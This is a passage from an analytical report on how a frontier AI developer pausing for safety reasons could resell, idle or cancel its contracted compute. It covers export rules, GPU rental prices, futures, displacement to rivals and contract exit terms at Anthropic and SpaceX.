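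The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed that exception on November 19, 2026. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to data centers that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go into such a data center needs a license. BIS decides applications case by case.

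Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold therefore equals the combined TPP of about 750 H100s, less than 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster.

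Several parts of the rule matter to a developer looking for tenants:

- It covers changes of use. If a developer has used chips abroad for its own training and a Chinese company then takes over that capacity, the owner, the operator or another party to the change may need a license.
- It covers indirect access, so renting through a broker does not remove the requirement. Data centers have to investigate who owns and controls their customers.
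- Data centers that share work over a network as a single system count together. Splitting a tenant's machines among linked sites doesn't keep it under the threshold.
- Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use, are exempt.

Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

The new license requirement doesn't seem to cover chips that never leave the United States, although *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the rule as covering any data center, anywhere. The rule requires a license only for exports, reexports and "in-country" transfers, and in US export law "in-country" means within a foreign country. BIS's summary also refers to overseas data centers. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could change the rule.

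Another part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the required reports are filed. A US developer with leased chips in Malaysia could lose that exemption for any chips it transferred outright to a foreign company.

### Finding tenants

If the supplier agrees to a sublease, the developer can approach likely tenants itself or pay a broker to find them. A broker can also keep the developer's name private, which the developer may want if it has not announced its pause.

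Little is publicly known about such sales. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calls the market opaque and asks which AI startup bought too much capacity and is now selling it at a discount. His question suggests that resale already happens, but it doesn't show how much capacity is resold or what buyers pay.

A rental marketplace lists machines from many owners and works best for small amounts. Cloud companies' standard reservations give an idea of the usual sizes. AWS's Capacity Blocks reserve clusters of 1 to 64 instances for up to six months (AWS, 2026). AWS News Feed's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions* (2024) gives the maximum as 512 GPUs or 1,024 Trainium chips. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would take 196 GPU blocks of that size.

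A developer can sell a large block of capacity quickly by auction, even without knowing what it is worth. But the auction needs several bidders who can use that much capacity, because with only one serious bidder the price could be very low.

### What a quoted price measures

Most quoted prices are in dollars per GPU-hour, the cost of renting one GPU for an hour. That makes very different products look alike. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, gives these prices in an article for the rental marketplace Akash, updated in November:

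| H100 rental | $ per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Spot capacity, which the supplier can take back | Sometimes below 2 |
| Most single GPUs, on demand | 2 to 7 |
| Most expensive eight-GPU machines from hyperscalers, on demand | About 12.29 |
| Market median, according to one aggregator | About 3.39 |

Contract length explains some of the differences in price. An on-demand customer can leave at any time, so the supplier charges for the risk that the machine will sit idle. A customer that signs for a year takes on that risk and usually pays less per hour. Cluster size and network also affect the price, because a single GPU is enough to run a small model, but training a large one requires thousands of GPUs with fast links between them.

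Price indices combine many quotes into one number. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes indices for the H100, the older A100 and the newer B200. The research firm collects prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and aggregators, adds contract prices from its own surveys, and calculates a weighted average. It publishes a separate index for one-year H100 contracts.

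Price indices for the same chip can disagree. The reference guide *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* compares two H100 indices in late May 2026. The index from Silicon Data, a company that tracks GPU prices, had risen steadily to $2.64, while the one from its competitor Ornn had jumped to about $3.20 and then dropped to $2.63. If a developer's sublease tied the rent to an index, the developer could have received quite different rent that month depending on which index the contract named.

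### Why one GPU's price doesn't value a cluster

At $2.64 an hour, 100,000 H100s running all year would bring in $2.3 billion. A seller would be unlikely to get exactly that amount.

The price indices mostly reflect rentals far smaller than 100,000 chips. A developer that offered that many at once would have to find far more buyers, and would probably have to cut its price to rent them all out. It would also pay brokers' fees and support costs, and earn nothing from unrented machines.

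A company training a very large model might pay extra for 100,000 chips on one fast network, because they can do work that the same number scattered across many sites can't. But few companies train models that large, and a developer that paused for safety reasons may not want to rent to them. Tenants that only run models for customers have little use for the network, so they have little reason to pay for it.

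Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 shows how much a whole cluster can rent for during a shortage. If the original rent of $1.25 billion a month covered only the site's roughly 220,000 GPUs, it came to about $7.80 per GPU-hour, roughly three times the H100 indices in the same month. The comparison is rough because some of the chips may be newer than the H100.

### H100 prices from 2023 to 2026

The H100 has the longest price record of the chips that frontier developers still use in large numbers. The table combines figures from several sources, so only rows that name the same index can be compared directly.

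| Date | Measure | $ per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | AWS list price, eight-GPU machine | Above 7.50 |
| September 2024 | Silicon Data index | 3.06 |
| June 2025 | Silicon Data index | 2.36 |
| December 2025 | Range of rental prices | 2.85 to 3.50 |
| Late May 2026 | Silicon Data index | 2.64 |
| Late May 2026 | Ornn index | 2.63 |
| November 2026 | Aggregator's median | About 3.39 |

The consultancy IntuitionLabs reports that in mid-2023 AWS often listed machines with eight H100s at more than $60 an hour. The H100 was then the fastest GPU for AI training and hard to get.

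Prices fell over the next two years as supply caught up. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025), the source of the next three rows, reports that more than 300 providers had entered the market. According to IntuitionLabs, AWS cut its H100 price by about 44% in June 2025, and by the end of that year some smaller clouds charged as little as $1.49.

The Silicon Data index fell 23% from September 2024 to June 2025, which is a better measure of what a reseller would have lost over those nine months than Crosley's figure of 64%. Crosley measures the whole decline from a peak of $8 in late 2024, but $8 can't have been a typical price by then, because the index was already at $3.06 in September.

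Prices started rising around the end of 2025. The Silicon Data guide reports a 10% rise in H100 rents between December and January. Around the end of the first quarter of 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the increase in H100 rental prices at 40%. It attributed the shortage to demand for Anthropic's models and its coding tool, wider use of open models, and AI companies spending newly raised money on GPUs. AWS raised its prices too. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports a 15% increase for one type of GPU machine in Northern California, from $43.26 to $49.75 an hour.

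Supply was also tight. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* cites rising costs for the fast memory that GPUs need and waits of three to seven months for some of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Customers that can't get new chips have to rent older ones, which helps explain why the H100 became more expensive in its fourth year on the market.

The rise was uneven. LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* reports that an Ornn product tied to H100 rents reached a record $2.94 on May 25, 2026, then fell by between 3% and 9%.

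A developer with B200s to rent out can't work out their value from an H100 index, because the two chips' prices can move separately. When the B200 reached the market in September 2025, it cost more per hour than the H200, an improved H100 with more memory. Tunguz reports that this gap shrank to $0.28 an hour by November as supply arrived, then widened to $1.80 in the spring of 2026. In March 2026, the B200's rental price rose 24% while the H100's barely moved.

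### Futures on GPU rents

Futures may eventually let a developer protect itself against falling rents. A developer that expects to have spare H100s next summer could sell futures at $3 per GPU-hour. If the rental index then falls to $2, the developer receives $1 per GPU-hour, which makes up for the lower rent. If the index rises to $4, the developer pays $1 per GPU-hour. These futures settle in cash, so the developer would still have to find a tenant.

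In late November 2026, the main US exchanges were still waiting for permission to offer futures on GPU rents. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) described plans by CME Group, a large US exchange company, for futures on H100 and B200 rents. *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, would not approve them in time, and it did not. On October 23, CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, was still hoping for approval "sooner rather than later", according to *CME on Track for Record Year* (Basar, 2026).

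Srinivasan (2026), in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*, reported on November 18 that the exchanges Nodal and Architect were also seeking approval. Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, reports that Duffy questioned why CME's review was taking so long when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product.

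Even an active futures market would work differently from the oil market. An oil trader can buy a barrel today, store it and deliver it next year, which keeps today's price and next year's price close together. Nobody can store a GPU-hour, as 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, an article on the CME plan. If many new data centers are due to open next year, the futures price could be far below today's rent, and a developer that sold futures would lock in that lower price.

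### Why TPUs and Trainium are harder to resell

A developer that owes much of its money to Google and Amazon, as Anthropic does, may have many TPUs and Trainium chips to rent out. It would have trouble renting them at near the price of comparable Nvidia chips.

The main obstacle to reselling TPU or Trainium capacity is software. Most AI companies write their code for Nvidia GPUs, and their engineers know how to debug and optimize it on that hardware. To use TPUs or Trainium, a new tenant has to adapt its code, test it and often rewrite the parts that matter most for speed. A company that plans to use the chips for five years might accept that extra work, but one renting them only for the length of a pause would get little done before it had to leave.

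The supplier is also likely to compete with the developer for buyers. Google rents TPUs to its own cloud customers, and Amazon does the same with Trainium. If either refused to allow a sublease, the developer couldn't simply switch to another supplier of the same chips.

Finally, buyers and sellers of TPU capacity have no widely used price to start from. SemiAnalysis' composite indices cover only Nvidia chips, and CME's planned futures would too. Silicon Data also tracks an AMD chip. A developer with TPUs to rent out would have to negotiate each price, probably with a handful of companies that already know how to use them.

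The developer could avoid part of this problem by selling a service that runs on the chips, such as access to a model, because customers don't care whether a TPU or a GPU produces the answer. For the same reason, it could move its own customers onto the TPUs and rent out the GPUs they had been using, if its contracts allow it and its models run well on both.

### What the example developer might recover

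A rough estimate of the income from resale is:

recovery = capacity offered × share placed × price as a share of contract cost

The capacity offered is valued at what the developer pays for it. The share placed depends on how long the machines are rented as well as how many are, so if the developer rents out all of them six months into a one-year pause, the share is 50%. The price should be net of brokers' fees and other selling costs.

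In the example, the developer has $20 billion of capacity to resell. In a tight market, it resells 90% at the full contract cost and recovers $18 billion. In a glut, it resells 50% at 40% of the contract cost and recovers $4 billion. The table also shows some cases in between.

| Share placed | Price at 40% of cost | Price at 75% of cost | Price at 100% of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4.0 billion | $7.5 billion | $10.0 billion |
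| 70% | $5.6 billion | $10.5 billion | $14.0 billion |
| 90% | $7.2 billion | $13.5 billion | $18.0 billion |

The developer can partly choose its outcome in the table through the price it sets. If it could resell only 50% of the capacity at full price but 90% at a 25% discount, offering the discount would bring in another $3.5 billion.

Past H100 prices give some idea of whether the price assumptions are reasonable. In the next table, a hypothetical developer agrees to pay the market rate on one date and rents the machines out at the market rate on another.

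| Price the developer pays | Price the tenant pays | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| $7.50 (AWS list price, mid-2023) | $2.36 (Silicon Data, June 2025) | 31% |
| $3.06 (Silicon Data, September 2024) | $2.36 (Silicon Data, June 2025) | 77% |
| $2.36 (Silicon Data, June 2025) | $2.64 (Silicon Data, May 2026) | 112% |

The 40% assumption is therefore severe but possible. The 31% case probably exaggerates the loss, since a large developer in 2023 would have negotiated a price well below AWS's list price. The full-cost assumption looks reasonable for a developer that signed in mid-2025 and rented out its machines a year later. It looks much less reasonable for the expensive short-term capacity that Anthropic bought in the third quarter of 2026, if rents fell before Anthropic found a tenant.

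There is much less evidence on the share of capacity placed, because nobody publishes how long large resellers wait for tenants. Anthropic's short-term spending in that quarter ran at $20 billion a year, and one more buyer of that size could take everything the example developer has to offer. But if the developer had been such a buyer itself, its pause would remove that demand just as it put its own machines up for rent. If several developers paused together, they would be selling to a smaller group of buyers, and the glut figures would be the better guide.

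Chip type could reduce both the share of capacity the developer resells and the share of its cost the developer recovers. Suppose half of the $20 billion is for Nvidia GPUs and half is for TPUs and Trainium. If the developer resells 90% of the GPU capacity at full cost and 50% of the rest at 40% of cost, it recovers $9 billion from the GPUs and $2 billion from the rest, or $11 billion in total, even though the GPU market is tight.

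Resale is much less useful in a short pause, such as the six-week delay that frees $1.2 billion of capacity. If the developer needs two weeks to get consent and move tenants in, and one week to move them out, it can rent out the machines for only three weeks. If it rented out every machine at full cost, it would recover $0.6 billion.

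## Who ends up using the released capacity

Other AI developers are the most likely tenants for the example developer's $20 billion of spare capacity, because they need the most compute and can pay for it. If they use it to train more capable models, they partly undo the pause.

### Why a pause could help rivals

Compute was scarce in late 2026, so rivals would probably have used more if they could get it. Suppliers want to earn money from their machines, and many have lenders to repay. Several suppliers, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, also build their own models. Forlini quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that its big cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs".

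If Anthropic paused and its contract gave no credit for unused capacity, Google could collect its full minimum payment while training its own Gemini models on the TPUs Anthropic had stopped using. Google might learn of the pause before the public does, since the prospectus also warns that suppliers may "gain insight" into Anthropic's compute requirements.

But rivals also have less to copy when a leading developer stops, and much of China's progress comes from copying US models and methods. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months, yet estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted. That estimate assumes that every US developer stops, so one company's pause would have a weaker effect.

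Amodei argues that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, other companies become more interested in that practice. If rivals copied a pause, they would do less capability work too. However, a pause costs far more than most safety practices, so they have less reason to copy it.

### How SpaceX came to rent Colossus to Anthropic

No developer is known to have released capacity to others because of a safety pause. The closest cases are commercial, and the largest is SpaceX's rental of its Colossus data centers.

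Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built Colossus 1 for its Grok models, and SpaceX later acquired xAI. The GPUs that Anthropic rented there in May 2026 include H100s, H200s and newer GB200s, according to xAI's announcement.

Colossus 1's mix of chip generations was part of the reason SpaceX rented it out. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble linking the site to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. Aging network equipment and the different generations of chips made this harder. In a large training run, chips repeatedly wait for one another, so the slowest chips and longest links hold up the rest. A signal takes about 0.16 milliseconds to travel 10 miles through fiber and back, but only a few microseconds to cross a building.

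These problems matter much less for serving customers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* quotes Anthropic's plan to use the machines for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers.

SpaceX gave a different motive in its share prospectus, presenting the deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* reports that Musk denied that weak demand for Grok had left SpaceX with much spare capacity. He said the newer Colossus 2 would run only Grok and the company's other AI tools. These accounts could all be true if Colossus 1 had spare capacity mainly because it suited Grok poorly.

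SpaceX soon rented out part of Colossus 2 as well. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that by June the Anthropic deal covered about 325,000 GPUs across both sites, which would put the original rent at about $5.30 per GPU-hour. SpaceX was also training its next model, Grok 5, on Colossus 2, according to a prospectus passage that Willison (2026) quotes.

Two more AI developers followed. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Google agreed in June to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs. Reflection AI, a startup that plans to let anyone download its models, agreed to pay $150 million a month from July. According to eWeek, Reflection's deal was the first to draw only on Colossus 2.

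SpaceX also told the SEC that if Anthropic left, the capacity could "easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for SpaceX's own models, as Cape Fear Advisors reports. SpaceX had a reason to sound confident, because the SEC had asked why it hadn't filed the Anthropic contracts and it was arguing that its business did not depend on Anthropic. But Musk had publicly said much the same a few days earlier, writing that if compute became very scarce, "we might need it back".

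*SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that rent from the two companies made up more than half of SpaceX's revenue by November. Musk had meanwhile sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026), he also said that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts of capacity, more than 30 times the power of Colossus 1. However, Musk is the seller and benefits from the impression of strong demand.

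SpaceX was in much the same position as a pausing developer with machines to rent out, and it quickly found customers, all of them AI developers. But SpaceX owned the machines, so it didn't need a supplier's consent, and it chose its customers for commercial reasons. A developer that paused for safety reasons could turn AI developers away if it were willing to accept less rent.

### Capacity that Microsoft and OpenAI turned down

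In March 2025 CoreWeave announced a contract to supply OpenAI with up to $11.9 billion of compute. Semafor reported the same month that Microsoft had declined an option to buy about $12 billion of CoreWeave's capacity, and that OpenAI had taken it instead. The similar amounts support the report but don't prove that the same machines were involved.

If the report is right, CoreWeave quickly found another frontier developer for the capacity. The case is weaker evidence about displacement, because OpenAI might have used some of this capacity even if Microsoft, then its main cloud supplier, had bought it. The case also differs from a pause because Microsoft held only an option, which it could decline without owing anything, while a pausing developer has already promised to pay.

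The second case involves Stargate's main site, in Abilene, Texas. From mid-2025, OpenAI, Oracle and the site's builder, Crusoe, discussed expanding it from about 1.2 to 2.0 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, attributes the talks' failure to difficult financing terms and OpenAI's changing forecasts of what it needed. But Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, as saying that the company had chosen to put the extra capacity "in other locations".

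Katti's statement came in March 2026. By the end of that month, Microsoft had leased the expansion, about 700 megawatts, from Crusoe, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*. Nvidia and Meta had reportedly been interested too. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) projects that by the end of 2027 the site will have as much computing power as about 1.5 million H100s, and that Microsoft will probably use the capacity itself.

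Microsoft therefore got a building project that would take more than a year and a half to reach that size. A developer that gave up a similar site at the start of a one-year pause would help a rival only after the pause ended. OpenAI also moved its plans to other sites, so the total capacity available to AI developers may have grown. A pausing developer would not replace the site it gave up.

### Measuring displacement

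The formula for displacement is:

displacement = rivals' added capability work ÷ capacity released

Both amounts use the price the pausing developer pays for the capacity. Suppose the example developer offers $20 billion worth and finds tenants for $18 billion. Rivals take $12 billion worth and companies outside AI take the rest. If the rivals use half of theirs for capability work, in line with OpenAI's split in 2025, they add $6 billion of such work. Displacement is then $6 billion out of the $20 billion offered, or 30%.

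The developer stopped $35 billion of its own capability work, so the industry's total capability work still falls by $29 billion. The table shows how that reduction changes depending on who the tenants are and what they do with the capacity.

| $ billion | Rivals rent | Rivals' added capability work | Displacement | Fall in industry's capability work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals rent nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 35 |
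| Rivals rent two-thirds of the $18 billion, half for capability work | 12 | 6 | 30% | 29 |
| Rivals rent all of it, half for capability work | 18 | 9 | 45% | 26 |
| Rivals rent all of it, only for capability work | 18 | 18 | 90% | 17 |

Even in the last row, the pause cuts the total by $17 billion, because the developer moves $15 billion worth of capacity to customers and safety research and leaves $2 billion worth unrented.

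A rental can cause displacement even if the tenant doesn't use the rented machines for capability work. Anthropic said Colossus 1 would serve its subscribers, but if Anthropic would otherwise have served them on its other machines, the rental made those machines available to its researchers. To measure displacement, an outsider would have to compare all of the tenant's capability work with what it would have done without the rental.

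Rivals can also gain capacity indirectly. If a drug company moves its work from AWS to the pausing developer's machines, another AI developer can rent the GPUs the drug company was using. Similarly, if the pausing developer sells more of its own service and the new customers come from a rival, the rival loses revenue but has more machines free for research. Customers who leave the pausing developer for a rival take up some of the rival's machines but bring in money that could later pay for more.

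Displacement measures the amount of work, but the effect of that work on risk depends on who does it. A company two years behind the leaders might use the machines to repeat what others have already done, while the pausing developer's closest competitor could use them to build something new.

### What lowers and raises displacement

Many outside tenants are reluctant to rent TPUs and Trainium chips, but Google and Amazon can use their own chips right away. Handing TPUs back to Google could therefore cause more displacement than trying to sublease them.

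A rival with too few researchers to plan and check more experiments could do little more research with extra GPUs, although it could still use them to serve customers.

When power is scarce, whether a rival can use the released capacity depends on what the pausing developer releases. A rival without a powered building can't use chips alone, but it can use a working data center, and it may pay more for one than anyone else would.

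The US license rule for Chinese companies keeps some developers from renting large clusters abroad, which reduces how much of the released capacity goes to other frontier developers. Demand from outside frontier AI also reduces that amount, especially when it comes from organizations that would not otherwise have rented machines.

Displacement is likely to be highest when compute is scarce and the pausing developer has recent Nvidia GPUs on one fast network. A discount raises it further if rivals use the savings to rent more compute. A long pause also raises it, because rivals can plan large training runs around the machines. A rival offered the same cluster for only three weeks would have trouble using it for anything but short experiments or customer requests.

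### Keeping the capacity away from rivals

The developer can leave the machines idle. This prevents displacement completely, but in a tight market the example developer gives up $18 billion of rent. The developer also needs the right to keep others off the machines, which it has under most chip leases and contracts for dedicated blocks. Under a cloud contract with only a minimum commitment, the supplier can give unused machines to someone else unless the developer reserves them.

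The developer could also rent the capacity to rivals but forbid them to use it for capability work. The sublease would need to give the developer access to the tenant's records and the right to end the rental after a violation. It should also set in advance what the tenant would pay for a violation, because a court would find it hard to put a price on an extra training run.

Technical limits could support such a clause. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, proposes modifying data centers so that they can run only inference. A developer could do something similar by restricting traffic between groups of chips, since large training runs need that traffic and serving customers mostly doesn't. The tenant could still generate training data, or move its customers onto the rented machines and use its own machines for training. A clause that covered all of the tenant's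 compute would close this gap, but few rivals would accept it.

The developer could also rent only to universities and non-AI companies. It could check who a tenant is much more easily than what the tenant's machines are doing, although the contract would have to forbid tenants from passing the capacity on. University researchers also do capability work, sometimes with AI companies, so the developer would still need to ask about their projects. Many universities couldn't pay much. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies donate compute to outside nonprofits that work on AI safety, which would bring in no rent.

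The next table compares the three remedies in a tight market where, without a remedy, the developer would receive $18 billion and rivals would add $6 billion of capability work. Under the table's assumptions, contract limits require a 25% discount and stop half of the added work, while tenants outside AI rent half of the capacity at 40% of its cost. Half of what these tenants rent would replace machines they would have used elsewhere. Rivals would take two-thirds of those replaced machines and use half of the machines they take for capability work.

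| Remedy | Rent given up, $ billion | Capability work prevented, $ billion | Rent given up per $1 prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the machines idle | 18.0 | 6.0 | $3.00 |
| Limit use by contract | 4.5 | 3.0 | $1.50 |
| Rent only outside AI | 14.0 | 4.3 | $3.20 |

Contract limits are the most cost-effective of the three remedies if they stop half of the added work. If they stopped only a quarter, they would be no more cost-effective than leaving the machines idle. Renting the machines to customers outside AI would be slightly less cost-effective than idling them, but the machines would do something useful. All three remedies would cost less in a glut of computing capacity, because the developer would lose less rent.

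### Pausing alone or together

A developer that pauses alone can rent out its capacity at good prices because its rivals still want compute, but renting it helps those rivals. If all the leading developers pause together, none of them can use the others' machines to get ahead. However, each loses its best potential tenants while the others are also looking for tenants. Three companies like the example developer would put $60 billion of capacity on the market at once.

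The example developer would recover $18 billion in rent if it paused alone, using the earlier estimate for a tight market. In a joint pause, using the estimate for a glut, it would recover $4 billion, which is $14 billion less.

A developer might still be better off financially in a joint pause than pausing alone, because it wouldn't risk losing customers to rivals' newer models. If its revenue is about $120 billion a year, losing 12% of that would cost it roughly as much as the fall in rent. But in a joint pause, every developer would be trying to serve more customers with its freed machines, so the price of AI services would probably fall.

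If most of the leading developers paused but one did not, the result could be worse than either extreme. The paused developers would compete for a few tenants, so rents would fall and the remaining developer could rent a great deal of compute cheaply. Those that paused would lose most of their resale income and still help a rival.

Some proposals make a pause conditional on others taking part. Fudan University describes a report that calls for leading developers in several countries to stop at the same time, with effective verification. According to the report, a pause by one developer would accomplish much less.

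Lifland favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the effort is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown.

A long joint pause also leaves a large stock of unused machines that developers could quickly restart. The AI Futures Project warns that if an international agreement broke down, this unused compute could lead to very rapid progress. Developers would still have their capacity under contract, and those that had paused on condition that their rivals did too would have a strong reason to restart at once.

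## Ending or shrinking contracts under their own terms

A developer that resells its capacity still owes its supplier. Ending the contract removes that debt, but the developer can do this only in ways the contract allows. Some contracts let a customer leave for any reason after giving notice, but most of the largest ones allow it only if the supplier fails to perform. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade, largely under deals it could not cancel.

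### Orders not yet placed

Limiting commitments in advance is easier for a developer than getting out of them later. EconoTimes reports that Amodei plans Anthropic's compute around a low-growth forecast, near the 10th percentile, so that the company can still pay if demand disappoints. Anthropic also delays ordering accelerators for its leased buildings "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to its S-1, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors.

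Large buyers often hold options or sign preliminary agreements before a binding lease, and they can let these lapse. In early 2025, Microsoft let preliminary agreements for more than a gigawatt of data-center capacity expire, according to analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen. This costs little, but it only prevents future bills. If a developer owes $70 billion over the next 12 months, letting such agreements lapse would barely reduce that sum, because the developer has already placed the orders behind nearly all of it.

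### Leaving on notice

Of the large agreements Anthropic has described, it can end only those with SpaceXAI without giving a reason. The terms changed within months, and the two companies' filings describe them differently. The table is based on the comparison by Cape Fear Advisors.

| Source and date | Before either side can give notice | Notice | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX prospectus, June 12 | Three months | 90 days | Early November 2026 |
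| SpaceX quarterly report, August 4 | Generally "a number of months" | 90 days | Not stated |
| Anthropic S-1, October 26 | Until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other | 90 days | Early April and end of May 2027 |

An outsider relying on the June prospectus would have expected that Anthropic could leave by early November. But by then Anthropic had agreed to stay until the following spring and to pay about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, up from $1.25 billion. The August report was accurate, but it didn't name Anthropic and was too vague to reveal the change. The buyer's latest filing is the better guide to a contract like this.

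SpaceX told the SEC that either side could end the contract this way "without adverse contractual consequences", which suggests that neither would owe a fee for leaving. Musk wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short contract term.

SpaceX can also cancel the contract. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November 2026 that if compute became scarcer, SpaceX could cancel and offer Anthropic a new contract at two to three times the price. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports Musk's reply that SpaceX bears a risk too, because it would earn less if compute became plentiful and cheap. A developer that keeps such a contract through a pause therefore can't be sure of having the machines when it resumes work.

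Musk has also claimed that SpaceX can "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity (Fortune, 2026), but it is unclear whether the contract contains such a clause.

SpaceX's other large customers have similar exit terms. Google pays about $920 million a month and, from 2027, can end its contract on 90 days' notice, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). At that rate, Google would pay about $2.8 billion during the notice period.

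### When the supplier delivers late

A buyer has a much stronger basis for ending a contract when the supplier delivers late than when the buyer's own plans change. Buyers need to know when their machines will arrive, so they can often insist on a right to cancel if delivery is late. A take-or-pay clause is little help to a supplier that has made nothing available. Payments for late capacity have usually not begun, so the buyer can avoid the whole cost, whereas a buyer that leaves halfway through a contract has already paid for half of it.

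A developer can gain the right to cancel a contract within months of signing it, as Anthropic did with Lambda. In late August 2026, Anthropic agreed to buy about $35 billion of cloud computing from a site that the data-center company Hut 8 was developing in Nueces County, Texas, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). By November 10, Lambda had missed a deadline and Anthropic could cancel, though Anthropic told investors that it had no current intention of doing so.

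Accounts of the missed deadline differ. 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026) says Lambda failed to finish the data center on time, while Patience says it missed a lease deadline. Patience's account is more likely, because the November 2 amendment already made the commitment depend on Lambda securing a lease, and nobody would expect a site of that size to be finished ten weeks after the deal.

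A developer in Anthropic's position has a reason to preserve its right to cancel without using it, because if it later pauses, it can cancel $34.9 billion of commitments without having to justify the pause to anyone. But many contracts set a time limit for using such a right, and a buyer that continues with the contract as usual may lose it. The developer should therefore tell the supplier in writing that it is keeping the right.

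Anthropic's right to cancel Microsoft tranches is harder to value. Sean describes the contract as non-cancelable except for Microsoft's breach or, tranche by tranche, for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. If that includes tranches that are not yet due, Anthropic could drop most of the $44.9 billion contract, which began only in November 2026. If it includes only overdue tranches, Anthropic can cancel a tranche only after Microsoft misses its delivery date. The second reading fits better because Anthropic reports the contract as a firm minimum, so an outsider should count only late tranches as cancelable unless the contract's wording shows otherwise.

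In February 2025 TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two data-center operators, in some cases citing delays to buildings or power. The analysts thought Microsoft was really leaving because it had contracted for more capacity than it expected to need. In March they reported that it had walked away from about two gigawatts of projects over six months, and that Google and Meta had taken some of them. Microsoft said only that it might adjust its plans in some areas. If the analysts were right, Microsoft used suppliers' delays to leave some contracts it no longer needed, and a pausing developer could do the same.

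Anthropic would have many contracts to check. Parekh gives its planned capacity as 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028, so two-thirds of the 2028 figure has yet to arrive. Smaller suppliers are the most likely to deliver late. Up to $44.6 billion of Anthropic's commitments to Nscale depend on financing that Patience says Nscale has not yet found.

### Breach, fees and postponement

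Anthropic can end its Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to cure it. A material breach is a failure serious enough to deprive the customer of much of what it is paying for, and curing it means fixing it within a set time. A few days of outages would probably not qualify. Anthropic also takes a large risk if it leaves on this ground, because if a court later finds that the breach was minor or that Amazon had cured it, Anthropic has itself broken the contract and owes damages.

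OpenAI's exit terms are mostly unknown, but they can be partly inferred from its suppliers' backlogs. Under US accounting rules, if a customer can leave without a substantial penalty, the supplier generally counts only the part of the contract that the customer can't cancel. Oracle's backlog rose from $138 billion to $455 billion in the quarter that ended in August 2025, and press reports attributed most of the increase to OpenAI. Oracle therefore seems to regard most of OpenAI's roughly $300 billion commitment as either impossible to cancel or cancellable only for a large fee. Oracle also has reason to resist an easy exit because of its own commitments. It later disclosed $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers, with terms of 15 to 19 years.

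If a contract lets the developer leave for a fee, the developer should compare what it would save by leaving with what it could earn by subleasing the machines. Suppose $2 billion remains to be paid on a contract and the exit fee is $1 billion. Leaving would save $1 billion, so the developer would do better to keep the contract if it could sublease the machines for $1.2 billion.

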